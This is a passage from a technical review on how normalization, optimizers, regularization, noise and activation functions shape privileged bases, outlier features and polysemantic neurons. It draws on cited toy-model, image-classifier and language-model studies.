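The average cosine similarity between the layer's activations for images of different concepts was about 0.74 with batch normalization and 0.05 with concept whitening. A value of 0 means that the activations are at right angles, and 1 means that they point in the same direction. A batch-normalized network trained with an extra loss for classifying the concepts from its first few channels still averaged about 0.74, so a layer can make concepts easy to classify without putting them at right angles.

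Concept whitening also made individual axes purer. Chen and colleagues ranked test images by their activation on a concept's axis and measured how consistently images of that concept ranked above images of 79 other concepts. The whitened axes generally did better than the best single channel of a standard network. This test is stricter than network dissection in one respect, because it uses the whole ranking rather than only the strongest activations.

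The meaning of an axis depended on the depth of the layer. The "airplane" axis responded to white or gray objects on blue backgrounds in the second layer, and to airplanes themselves only in later layers. The similarity experiment assigned concepts to seven axes, and the method does not align the remaining axes with features. Complete decorrelation may also be too strict, since airplanes and sky often appear together. Chen and colleagues suggest instead giving each group of related concepts its own set of channels and removing correlations only between groups.

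The similarity comparison doesn't include a network with whitening but no concept rotation. Dissecting such a network would show whether whitening alone makes a network lose its detectors, as the 2017 explanation implies.

### Which parts of layer normalization depend on the axes?

Transformers usually use layer normalization or a simpler variant called RMS normalization, which divides each activation by the root mean square of the whole layer:

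$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons. As in layer normalization, the division treats all directions alike, because the root mean square depends only on the length of the activation vector, which rotation doesn't change. The table compares the two methods:

| Operation | Layer norm | RMS norm | Does it single out the neuron axes? |
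|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Yes | No | No, only the one direction in which all neurons are equal |
| Divide by the overall size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiply by one gain per neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless all gains are equal |
| Add one shift per neuron | Yes | No | No, because the shift can rotate along with the activations |

For example, the activations (3, 4) have length 5, and a rotation can turn them into (5, 0). Dividing by the root mean square turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (5, 0) into about (1.41, 0), which both have length 1.41. If the gains are 2 and 1, the lengths become 2.04 and 2.83, so the rotation now changes the length of the output.

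Even the gains don't limit what the network can compute when a matrix multiplication follows them, as in the common transformer design that normalizes at the start of each block. The matrix can absorb the gains, and a rotated version of the network can then compute the same function. The gains can still affect which of these equivalent networks training produces.

### Normalization or Adam?

Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out other causes of the residual stream's privileged basis and came to suspect the Adam optimizer. In a 200-million-parameter language model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values, which would not be expected if features pointed in random directions.

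One experiment replaced layer normalization with a version of RMS normalization that has one gain for the whole layer, so that no part of the normalization depends on the axes. The model performed as well as before, and the extreme values remained and, if anything, became more common.

They then inserted fixed random rotations wherever the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotations don't change what the model can compute, but they separate the axes of the residual stream from the axes the layers compute in. One model used a single rotation for all layers, and another used a separate rotation for every read and write.

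Both models performed like the original. With the shared rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the layers' own axes. With independent rotations, only small traces of them remained. The extreme values therefore seem to require many layers that work in the same axes, each contributing a little.

Adam is the most obvious remaining cause because it adjusts every weight separately. Suppose the gradient for two weights is consistently (3, 4). Adam divides each value by its typical size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates, while SGD moves in the direction (3, 4) in either case. Elhage and colleagues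 did not train a model with SGD, but the later experiment that did found no privileged basis, which makes the evidence that Adam is the cause much stronger.

### Outlier features and networks without normalization

Neurons whose activations are much larger than those of the rest of the layer are called outlier features, although they are not properties of the input. They make it hard to store activations at low precision. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that removing normalization greatly reduces them. This seems at first to contradict the finding that layer normalization does not cause them.

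He and colleagues first computed the root mean square $s_j$ of each neuron's activations over many inputs, and then the kurtosis of these sizes across the layer:

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

This is 1 when all neurons are equally large and $d$ when one neuron accounts for everything. Elhage and colleagues instead compute kurtosis over the activations for one input at a time.

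Every kind of normalization tested led to outliers, including one with no learned gains. An alternative design removes the standard normalization layers and replaces their useful effects in two ways. It weakens each block's contribution to the residual stream, and it keeps training stable by normalizing the queries and keys, which attention uses to decide which earlier words are relevant. Models of this design with up to 1.2 billion parameters predicted text about as well as standard models. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard normalization layers, while peak kurtosis stayed below 10 without them.

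The optimizer also mattered. The following table gives the kurtosis, averaged over layers, of models with 125 million parameters. Each row adds one change to the row above, except the last, which restores Adam's usual damping constant.

| Training setup | With layer normalization | Without standard normalization |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW with dropout | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
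| Larger damping constant, which makes Adam less adaptive | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 1.2 |

SOAP runs AdamW in a rotated set of coordinates that it learns during training. It removed most of the outliers even with layer normalization. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers like Adam that rescale each weight separately.

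Their mathematics suggests how the two could interact. For $n$ inputs, with activations scaled so that the average square is 1, they show that

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt} + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

where each row of $X$ holds the activations for one input. The right side is large when different inputs produce similar activations. Then either the kurtosis or the second term on the left, which measures how strongly neurons vary together, has to be large too. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers was also the one where inputs looked most alike.

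This equation can't explain why outliers fall on particular axes. Suppose a layer of four neurons gives the same activations for every input. Those activations could be (2, 0, 0, 0), with a kurtosis of 4, or (1, 1, 1, 1), with a kurtosis of 1. One is a rotation of the other, and the right side of the equation is the same for both. Something that depends on the axes, such as Adam, must determine which one the network learns.

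The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. The outliers stayed when Elhage and colleagues removed only the parts of layer normalization that depend on the axes, but shrank when He and colleagues removed the whole operation, including the division that scales all directions equally. Normalization seems to help create a large shared component in the activations, which Adam seems to concentrate on a few axes.

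Dropout also appears to reduce outliers. Removing it raised kurtosis in both designs in the table, and from 4.5 to 28.8 in a third design with modified attention. Pressure towards equal loads would have this effect, but He and colleagues did not test that explanation. The toy-model comment that kurtosis rises with dropout doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because outliers are different from features on single neurons.

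Outliers are weak evidence of whether neurons are polysemantic. If the features are equally strong and average zero, the two neurons are equally large in both the plain and the rotated tiny code, so He and colleagues' kurtosis measure is 1 for both codes. A neuron can also be large on nearly every input without representing anything specific. The experiments show that optimizers and normalization can make some axes special, but not that the neurons on those axes become easier to interpret.

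### Layer normalization after the activation function

Normalization has a more direct effect on interpretability in a transformer's MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function called SoLU to push features onto single neurons:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_j = x_j\,\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

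SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax, a fraction that is close to 1 when that activation is much larger than all the others and small when many activations are similar. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so it weakens features that are spread over several neurons.

On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but models performed as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU restored almost all of the lost performance. Some of the researchers judged 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% with the usual activation function to about 60% with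 SoLU and layer normalization. In a model with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons per model.

A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two. The extra layer normalization alone may therefore make neurons look more interpretable, but this result also comes from only 60 neurons.

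These percentages may understate how useful ordinary MLP neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse description uses few neurons for any one computation, but each of those neurons could still take part in several unrelated computations.

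Layer normalization is suspected of bringing back the superposition that SoLU suppresses. In the example above, the activation vector for the concentrated feature is about seven times as long as the one for the spread-out feature. Layer normalization turns them into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which both have length 2. A spread-out feature can therefore regain its full strength whenever no concentrated feature is active at the same time.

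The sum in SoLU's denominator also doesn't affect the final result, because layer normalization cancels any factor that all neurons share. The model behaves exactly as if its activation function were $x_j e^{x_j}$. But the denominator differs from one input to the next, so before layer normalization it affects which inputs seem to activate a neuron most strongly. The researchers inspected neurons at that point, where spread-out features look weak.

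The researchers compared activations of different strengths before and after layer normalization to check whether hidden features were returning. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after layer normalization than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but we would expect this pattern if spread-out features were passing through as small activations.

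Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to give strong activations one clear meaning. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU with layer normalization gives more neurons a clear meaning when they fire strongly, but weak evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic.

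## What do weight decay, sparsity penalties and noise do?

SoLU encourages features to align with single neurons by changing the activation function. A penalty in the loss can have a similar effect, but only if its size depends on how features are oriented relative to the neuron axes. An L1 penalty meets this condition, but an L2 penalty doesn't. Weight decay can still change how many features a layer stores. The effect of noise depends on its distribution and on where it enters the network.

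### Why an L1 penalty favors single neurons

The comparison of the plain and rotated tiny codes extends to any number of neurons. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over $k$ neurons. Each weight is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the two norms are

$$\lVert w\rVert_2 = \sqrt{k\cdot\tfrac{1}{k}} = 1, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_1 = k\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{k}$$

Spreading a feature evenly from one neuron to four doubles its L1 norm, and spreading it over a hundred multiplies the L1 norm by ten. The L2 norm stays at 1, so an L2 penalty alone doesn't favor one neuron over a hundred. The L2 penalty could still matter indirectly in a layer with a ReLU, where a rotated code may need larger weights or extra biases to compute the same output.

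An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. Even if it confines each feature to a single neuron, two features can still share the same neuron.

### How two features end up on one neuron

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has plenty of neurons for all its features. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights and the course of training, not from a shortage of neurons.

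An earlier report on the same project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. This version has no biases, and it has at least as many hidden neurons ($m$) as features ($n$). Each training input contains exactly one feature at full strength. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the hidden activations, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

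where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first term penalizes reading the active feature at the wrong strength, the second penalizes false readings of other features, and the third is the L1 penalty. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The random starting weights give every feature a small positive or negative weight on every neuron.
2. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the L1 penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Apart from a constant factor, weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow and smaller ones shrink.
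3. Once the feature's length is close to 1, this threshold is about $1/\lVert W_i\rVert_1$. If a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, for example, the threshold is about 0.61, so only the first weight grows. As weights disappear, the threshold rises, until one neuron carries the whole feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.
4. Another feature goes through the same process. The chance that its largest starting weight is on the same neuron is $1/m$.
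5. If the two weights on that neuron have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the two features form an antipodal pair and both stay.

This takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$. After a tenth of that time, a feature in a very wide layer still uses about a hundred neurons.

Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features shares its largest starting neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of the pairs that share one have opposite signs, so about $n^2/4m$ neurons should end up with two features. In trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons roughly followed this formula. The last row of the table extends the formula beyond the widths tested.

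| Hidden neurons | Neurons per feature | Predicted neurons with two features |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 |

Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to make incidental polysemanticity rare, because the number of neurons must grow with the square of the number of features. Eliminating superposition requires only as many neurons as features.

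A layer with 4,096 neurons and 256 features is not in superposition, even though a few of its neurons respond to two features. Shi and colleagues also distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, arguing that a neuron's response to several features doesn't show why they share it.

The toy model's loss does not favor giving each feature its own neuron. If one neuron represents "dog" as +1 and "airplane" as −1, the outputs are correct for every training input, and the L1 penalty is the same as with separate neurons.

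This depends on the two features never occurring together. If a dog and an airplane appeared in the same input at equal strength, the activation would be zero and the model would miss both. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but said most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

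Even if two features sometimes occur together, this might not separate them once training has put both on one neuron. Suppose "dog" is one of them and now gets a small weight $\delta$ on an unused neuron. Because the weights are tied, this improves the reading of "dog" only in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to $\delta$. For small enough $\delta$, the added penalty always outweighs the improvement, so gradual training can't move the feature to the new neuron. Co-occurrence would have to affect training earlier, while the features are still spread over many neurons.

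The post suggests separating the features by duplicating the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continuing training. The copies might then diverge until each carries one feature, but the post reports no test of this.

It is unknown how much incidental polysemanticity real networks have. L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in ordinary training, as the post acknowledges. But the mechanism could still be common if something else, such as an activation function or noise, concentrates each feature on one neuron.

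### Which noise favors single neurons

Lecomte and colleagues also name neural noise as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. Noise can have this effect only if its distribution along the neuron axes differs from its distribution along other directions. Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong on every neuron doesn't meet this condition, because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged.

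A calculation shows what happens with other kinds of noise. Suppose the noise values $\xi_k$ on the neurons are independent and symmetric around zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$. A feature with direction $w$ of length 1 picks up the disturbance $w\cdot\xi$. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ for any direction, but its fourth moment depends on the axes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^4\big] = \sigma^4\Big[3+(\kappa-3)\sum_k w_k^4\Big]$$

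The sum is 1 if the feature is on one neuron and $1/k$ if it is spread evenly over $k$ neurons. Concentrating the feature makes large disturbances rarer if $\kappa$ is below 3, as it is for noise that never takes extreme values, while spreading the feature makes them rarer if $\kappa$ is above 3.

With a linear output, squared error depends only on the variance, so this difference affects training only if the network has a nonlinearity. Suppose the feature is absent and its output has a bias of $-\sigma$ followed by a ReLU, which blocks any disturbance smaller than $\sigma$. The table gives the average squared error, in units of $\sigma^2$, from the noise that gets through.

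| Noise on each neuron | Kurtosis | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Usually zero, but $\pm5\sigma$ in 4% of cases | 25 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

In the first row, noise on one neuron never exceeds the threshold, but noise from four neurons sometimes adds up to $2\sigma$. This kind of noise therefore pushes a network to put each feature on one neuron, much as an L1 penalty does, and two features could then land on the same neuron by chance. In the last row, spreading the feature across neurons makes each burst smaller, so the noise favors mixed or copied codes. The table shows that different kinds of noise can affect neurons differently, but it covers only one threshold, so it doesn't predict the result of a full training run.

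### Noise on the inputs

Even Gaussian noise on a network's inputs can single out the neuron axes, because the hidden layer has a ReLU. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. They used CIFAR-10 images, either as raw pixels or as lists of 256 numbers computed by another network. The networks learned to keep most neurons off for any given image, even without a sparsity penalty.

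This happens because of the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is $z$ on the clean image, and the input noise disturbs it with a standard deviation of 1. The next table compares the neuron's output with and without the noise.

| Clean value $z$ | Average change in output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
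| 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

A neuron whose pre-activation is far below zero blocks almost all the noise, so a neuron should stay off unless the reconstruction needs it. Near zero, the noise also raises the average output, because the ReLU removes negative disturbances but not positive ones. A neuron that has to be on should therefore have a pre-activation well above zero. Larger incoming weights don't help, since they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Instead, a neuron can respond strongly to a distinctive part of the data and have a negative bias that keeps it off otherwise.

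Bricken and colleagues derived a third effect, which arises because neurons share the input noise. If two active neurons have similar incoming weights, the noise pushes them in the same direction, and their errors add up in the output. This encourages neurons to learn different incoming weights.

The experiments agreed with these predictions. Up to a limit, biases became more negative and fewer neurons were active per image as the noise increased. Many neurons learned to detect localized edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. The biases also converged to nearly the same value, and a network whose neurons all shared one bias did about as well.

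According to an older theory, which uses an approximation for small noise, input noise adds a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Training with that penalty directly did not produce sparse activations. The approximation leaves out the effect of noise switching neurons on and off.

The resulting sparsity differs from what L1 penalties often produce. According to Bricken and colleagues, an L1 penalty on activations leaves many neurons dead, whereas their noisy training left none. Average activity can hide this difference. If 500 of 10,000 neurons are active for a typical image, the layer looks sparse, with 5% active. But if 9,000 neurons are dead, the remaining 1,000 have to represent all the features, and half of them are active for a typical image.

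Sparse coding, the traditional method with an L1 penalty, also needs a limit on the size of the weights. Otherwise the network can shrink its activations and enlarge the weights applied to them, which reduces the penalty without making the code sparser.

Input noise also differs from dropout in ways that matter for polysemanticity:

| | Dropout on hidden neurons | Gaussian noise on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
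| Effect on a neuron that is off | None | Can switch it on if it is near zero |
| Effect on an active neuron | Grows with its activation | Does not grow with its activation once it is well above zero |
| Errors in two identical neurons | Independent | Identical |
| Effect of splitting a feature between two copies | Halves the variance of the error | No benefit |

The last row follows from the one above it. Splitting a computation across duplicate neurons lowers dropout's penalty, but it doesn't reduce the error from input noise, because the noise disturbs every duplicate in the same way. Input noise therefore favors specialized neurons over duplicates.

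This makes input noise a more promising way to get distinct, clean neurons, but Bricken and colleagues only suggest that it could reduce polysemanticity. They measured how often neurons fired and looked at what the neurons' weights resembled, but did not count features per neuron.

Reconstructions became worse as the noise increased. But when the researchers trained with noise and then continued without it, activations stayed sparse, and final performance suffered only at the highest noise levels.

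### Weight decay and the number of stored features

Weight decay can't favor single neurons because of its symmetry, but it can determine how many features a layer represents. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control superposition in a toy model close to Elhage and colleagues' original.

In the main experiments on weight decay, the model had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. The features varied in frequency. In most runs, the $i$-th most common feature was active with a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes rare features rarer, and one feature was active per input on average. Each training step also changed the length of every feature's direction $W_i$, depending on the weight decay $\gamma$ and the learning rate $\eta$:

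$$W_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_i-\eta\gamma W_i & \text{if } \gamma\ge 0\\[2pt] W_i-\eta\gamma W_i\left(\dfrac{1}{\lVert W_i\rVert}-1\right) & \text{if } \gamma<0\end{cases}$$

The first line is ordinary weight decay. The second pulls every direction towards a length of 1, so that even rare features are represented in the layer. The researchers varied $\gamma$ from −1 to 1.

After training, most directions had a length close to either 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than ½. When $\gamma$ was small or negative, the model represented nearly all 1,000 features, far more than it had dimensions. When $\gamma$ was large, it represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the most common ones. Changing $\gamma$ had the same effect across a wide range of feature frequencies.

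The frequencies help to explain why, because weight decay shrinks every direction by the same fraction at each step, but a rare feature seldom produces a gradient that makes its direction grow. For a feature with its own dimension, under plain gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.1, a calculation shows that the direction grows from a small starting length only if the feature is active in more than about 2% of inputs. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so this exact figure doesn't apply to their models.

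Having fewer features in superposition made the model worse at reconstruction. At a weight decay of 0.1, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the features the model left out. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model with 50 dimensions that represents only the 50 most common of 1,000 features misses about 40% of all feature activations.

The difference grows with layer width. With strong superposition, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies. Without superposition, the loss should fall in proportion to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13% when $\alpha=1.2$.

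These results concern how many features share the layer, not how many share a neuron. The hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating it doesn't change the output or the weight decay penalty. A model that represents exactly as many features as it has hidden dimensions, all at right angles, could still spread each feature across every neuron. Weight decay can therefore remove superposition while leaving every neuron polysemantic.

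### Negative biases and weight decay

Bricken and colleagues' networks learned negative biases in response to noise. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) instead starts training with negative biases to make neurons monosemantic. A neuron with a negative bias stays off unless its input is strong enough, so a weak match with an unrelated feature does not activate it.

Initializing the biases with a negative mean rather than zero increased the share of monosemantic neurons. Wider models had more monosemantic neurons, but the share was highest when there was one neuron per feature. In the study, models could become more monosemantic without a higher loss, because training can reach several solutions that perform equally well but differ in how many of their neurons are monosemantic.

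Weight decay can undo this because it shrinks the biases while the network is still learning rare features, which take longer to learn. In models with very rare features, the negative bias had mostly disappeared before the network learned most of those features. For example, if weight decay halves the bias in the time a network needs to learn one feature, and a feature ten times rarer takes ten times as long, only about a thousandth of the bias will be left by then.

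Weight decay can either reduce or increase polysemanticity. It can reduce the number of features in a layer, which leaves fewer to share each neuron, but it can also remove the biases that keep neurons from responding to unrelated features. A simple way to separate the two effects would be to leave biases out of the decay, or to reduce the decay when features are rare.

### Rewarding class selectivity

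Another approach is to add the desired property of neurons to the loss. Leavitt and Morcos did this with the class-selectivity index. Their loss was

$$\text{classification loss} - a\,\overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the network's average selectivity. A positive $a$ rewards neurons for responding to one class more than to others, and a negative $a$ penalizes them for it.

Rewarding selectivity lowered test accuracy in all the networks and datasets tested. Penalizing selectivity was often harmless and sometimes helpful. It raised accuracy by more than 2% in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In the CIFAR-10 network that tolerated a 2.5-fold reduction in selectivity, reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

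This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective neurons, because the researchers changed selectivity directly instead of looking for a correlation. It is much weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons, because class selectivity is a poor measure of how many features a neuron represents. Accuracy may have fallen because rewarding selectivity discouraged useful features that several classes share, such as fur.

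### Making the weights sparse

A network can also have sparse weights, meaning that each neuron has few connections. Activations and weights can be sparse independently. A neuron can fire rarely while taking input from thousands of others, or fire all the time with only three inputs.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were exactly zero. They set a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights, rather than encouraging zeros with an L1 penalty. For several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts, and the connections between them were few enough to follow by hand.

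A strict limit on connections pulls features towards the neuron axes, as an L1 penalty on the weights does, because mixed features take more connections to read. Reading both features takes two connections in the plain tiny code and four in the rotated code.

At a fixed size, models with sparser weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need much more computing power than dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware is built for dense matrix multiplication.

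A small circuit for a chosen task also doesn't prove that its neurons are monosemantic, because the same neurons may have other roles on ordinary text.

### Do monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance?

Whether monosemantic neurons reduce performance depends partly on how a network gets them. In Liu and colleagues' model, a layer without superposition has to leave out features, which raises its loss. In the model of incidental polysemanticity, the layer has spare neurons, and moving one of two features to an empty neuron leaves the loss unchanged. The toy models with negative biases also became more monosemantic without a rise in loss. Monosemanticity should therefore reduce performance much less in a layer with spare neurons than in one with more features than neurons.

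Studies of larger networks disagree. Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning from Emergence* that monosemantic neurons limit the performance of large models, and proposed that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They designed a method that detects and suppresses these neurons during training, and reported improvements on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

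In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that Wang and colleagues' conclusion did not hold in other models. They then trained language models to give answers people prefer, adding a penalty on correlations between activations. The penalty made activations sparser and improved the results, which they took as evidence that monosemanticity is beneficial.

Neither result isolates the effect of monosemantic neurons. Suppressing a neuron that responds to one thing also acts as a regularizer, and could help for the same reasons dropout does. Removing correlations doesn't make neurons monosemantic, since the two neurons of the rotated tiny code mix features but are still uncorrelated when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. A fairer test would change how many features each neuron carries while keeping the number of stored features fixed.

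More recent evidence comes from networks that develop monosemantic neurons without any reward for them. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data from 25 clusters. In each cluster, the correct output depended on a different direction in the input. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn both which cluster an input belonged to and which direction mattered in that cluster.

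The researchers called a neuron specialized if its incoming weights lined up closely with the directions relevant to one cluster. They called a specialized neuron monosemantic if that cluster accounted for more than half of the neuron's total squared activation across clusters. The table compares four activation functions. Two of them, ReGLU and SwiGLU, are gated: each neuron passes one weighted sum through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it.

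| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialized | Monosemantic, among specialized | Both, among active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | about 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | about 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | about 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | about 41% |

Randomly oriented weights produced almost no specialized neurons, so training created this structure. The networks also needed less data than methods that learn one set of important directions for all inputs, and this advantage grew with the number of clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified setting, where the number of examples a neural network needs can grow polynomially with the number of clusters, while methods based on a single set of directions need a number that grows faster than any polynomial.

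This supports the view that specialized neurons can help a network learn, but the experiment compares neural networks with other methods rather than networks with monosemantic neurons and networks with polysemantic ones. The definition of monosemantic is also lenient, because a neuron can qualify with 60% of its squared activation coming from one cluster and the rest from another. Each input belongs to only one of 25 well-separated clusters, and the layer has 4,096 neurons, so these networks have far more room for specialized neurons than a layer that must store more features than it has neurons.

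## Do these effects show up in language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and toy models. The effects are harder to study in language models because few exist in matched versions with and without dropout. Studies of redundancy in language models mostly examine attention heads and whole layers instead of single neurons.

### How dropout fell out of use

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline of dropout in language models. Dropout's inventors used a rate of 50%. GPT-2, BERT and T5, all from 2018 to 2020, used 10%, and the developers of the more recent LLaMA models report no dropout.

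The main reason is that large models usually train on each piece of text only once. Memorizing a text doesn't help if it isn't repeated, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. Dropout still makes sense when data is limited. For that case, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggests using no dropout on the first pass through the data and more on each later pass. *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) found that dropout still helps models with fewer than 100 million parameters when they overfit.

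Other methods are still in use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists RMS normalization in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open OLMo models still use weight decay. For models like these, the effects of normalization, weight decay and the optimizer matter more than those of dropout.

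Dropout is still relevant to interpretability because researchers often study GPT-2. But GPT-2 applies dropout to the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks as they enter the residual stream, not to the MLP neurons. Those neurons are like conv5 in the ordinary AlexNet, which had no dropout of its own but fed layers that did. Any pressure towards redundancy would affect them only indirectly.

### Matched models with and without dropout

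The main experiment by Liu, Bauer and Manning comes closest to a controlled test. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predicts the next word. The versions of each model differed only in dropout, and each saw its training text once.

The models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions after further training. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance, and in the larger Pythia model a dropout rate of 30% hurt it more than 15% did.

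They then tested whether dropout changes how BERT stores facts. If a model keeps several independent copies of a fact, an edit to only one copy should fail on some phrasings of the question. They shuffled facts to pair each subject with a wrong answer, edited the models to give those answers, and tested them on phrasings not used in the editing.

The result depended on the editing method. MEND, which learns to convert a training gradient into a targeted change of the weights, succeeded more often on the model without dropout if the model had trained for long enough. ReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the activations within a small subspace, worked about equally well on both models.

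Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout made BERT store multiple copies of facts. The MEND result fits this, but the model without dropout was also the better language model, which might instead explain why it was easier to edit. Unlike Pona's toy-model study, theirs didn't compare models with equal loss. They also considered the usual methods for locating facts inside a network unreliable and didn't use them, so the experiment doesn't show where either model stored facts.

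The study did not count how many features each neuron responds to, so even if the copies exist, their neurons could be monosemantic or polysemantic.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct answer, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

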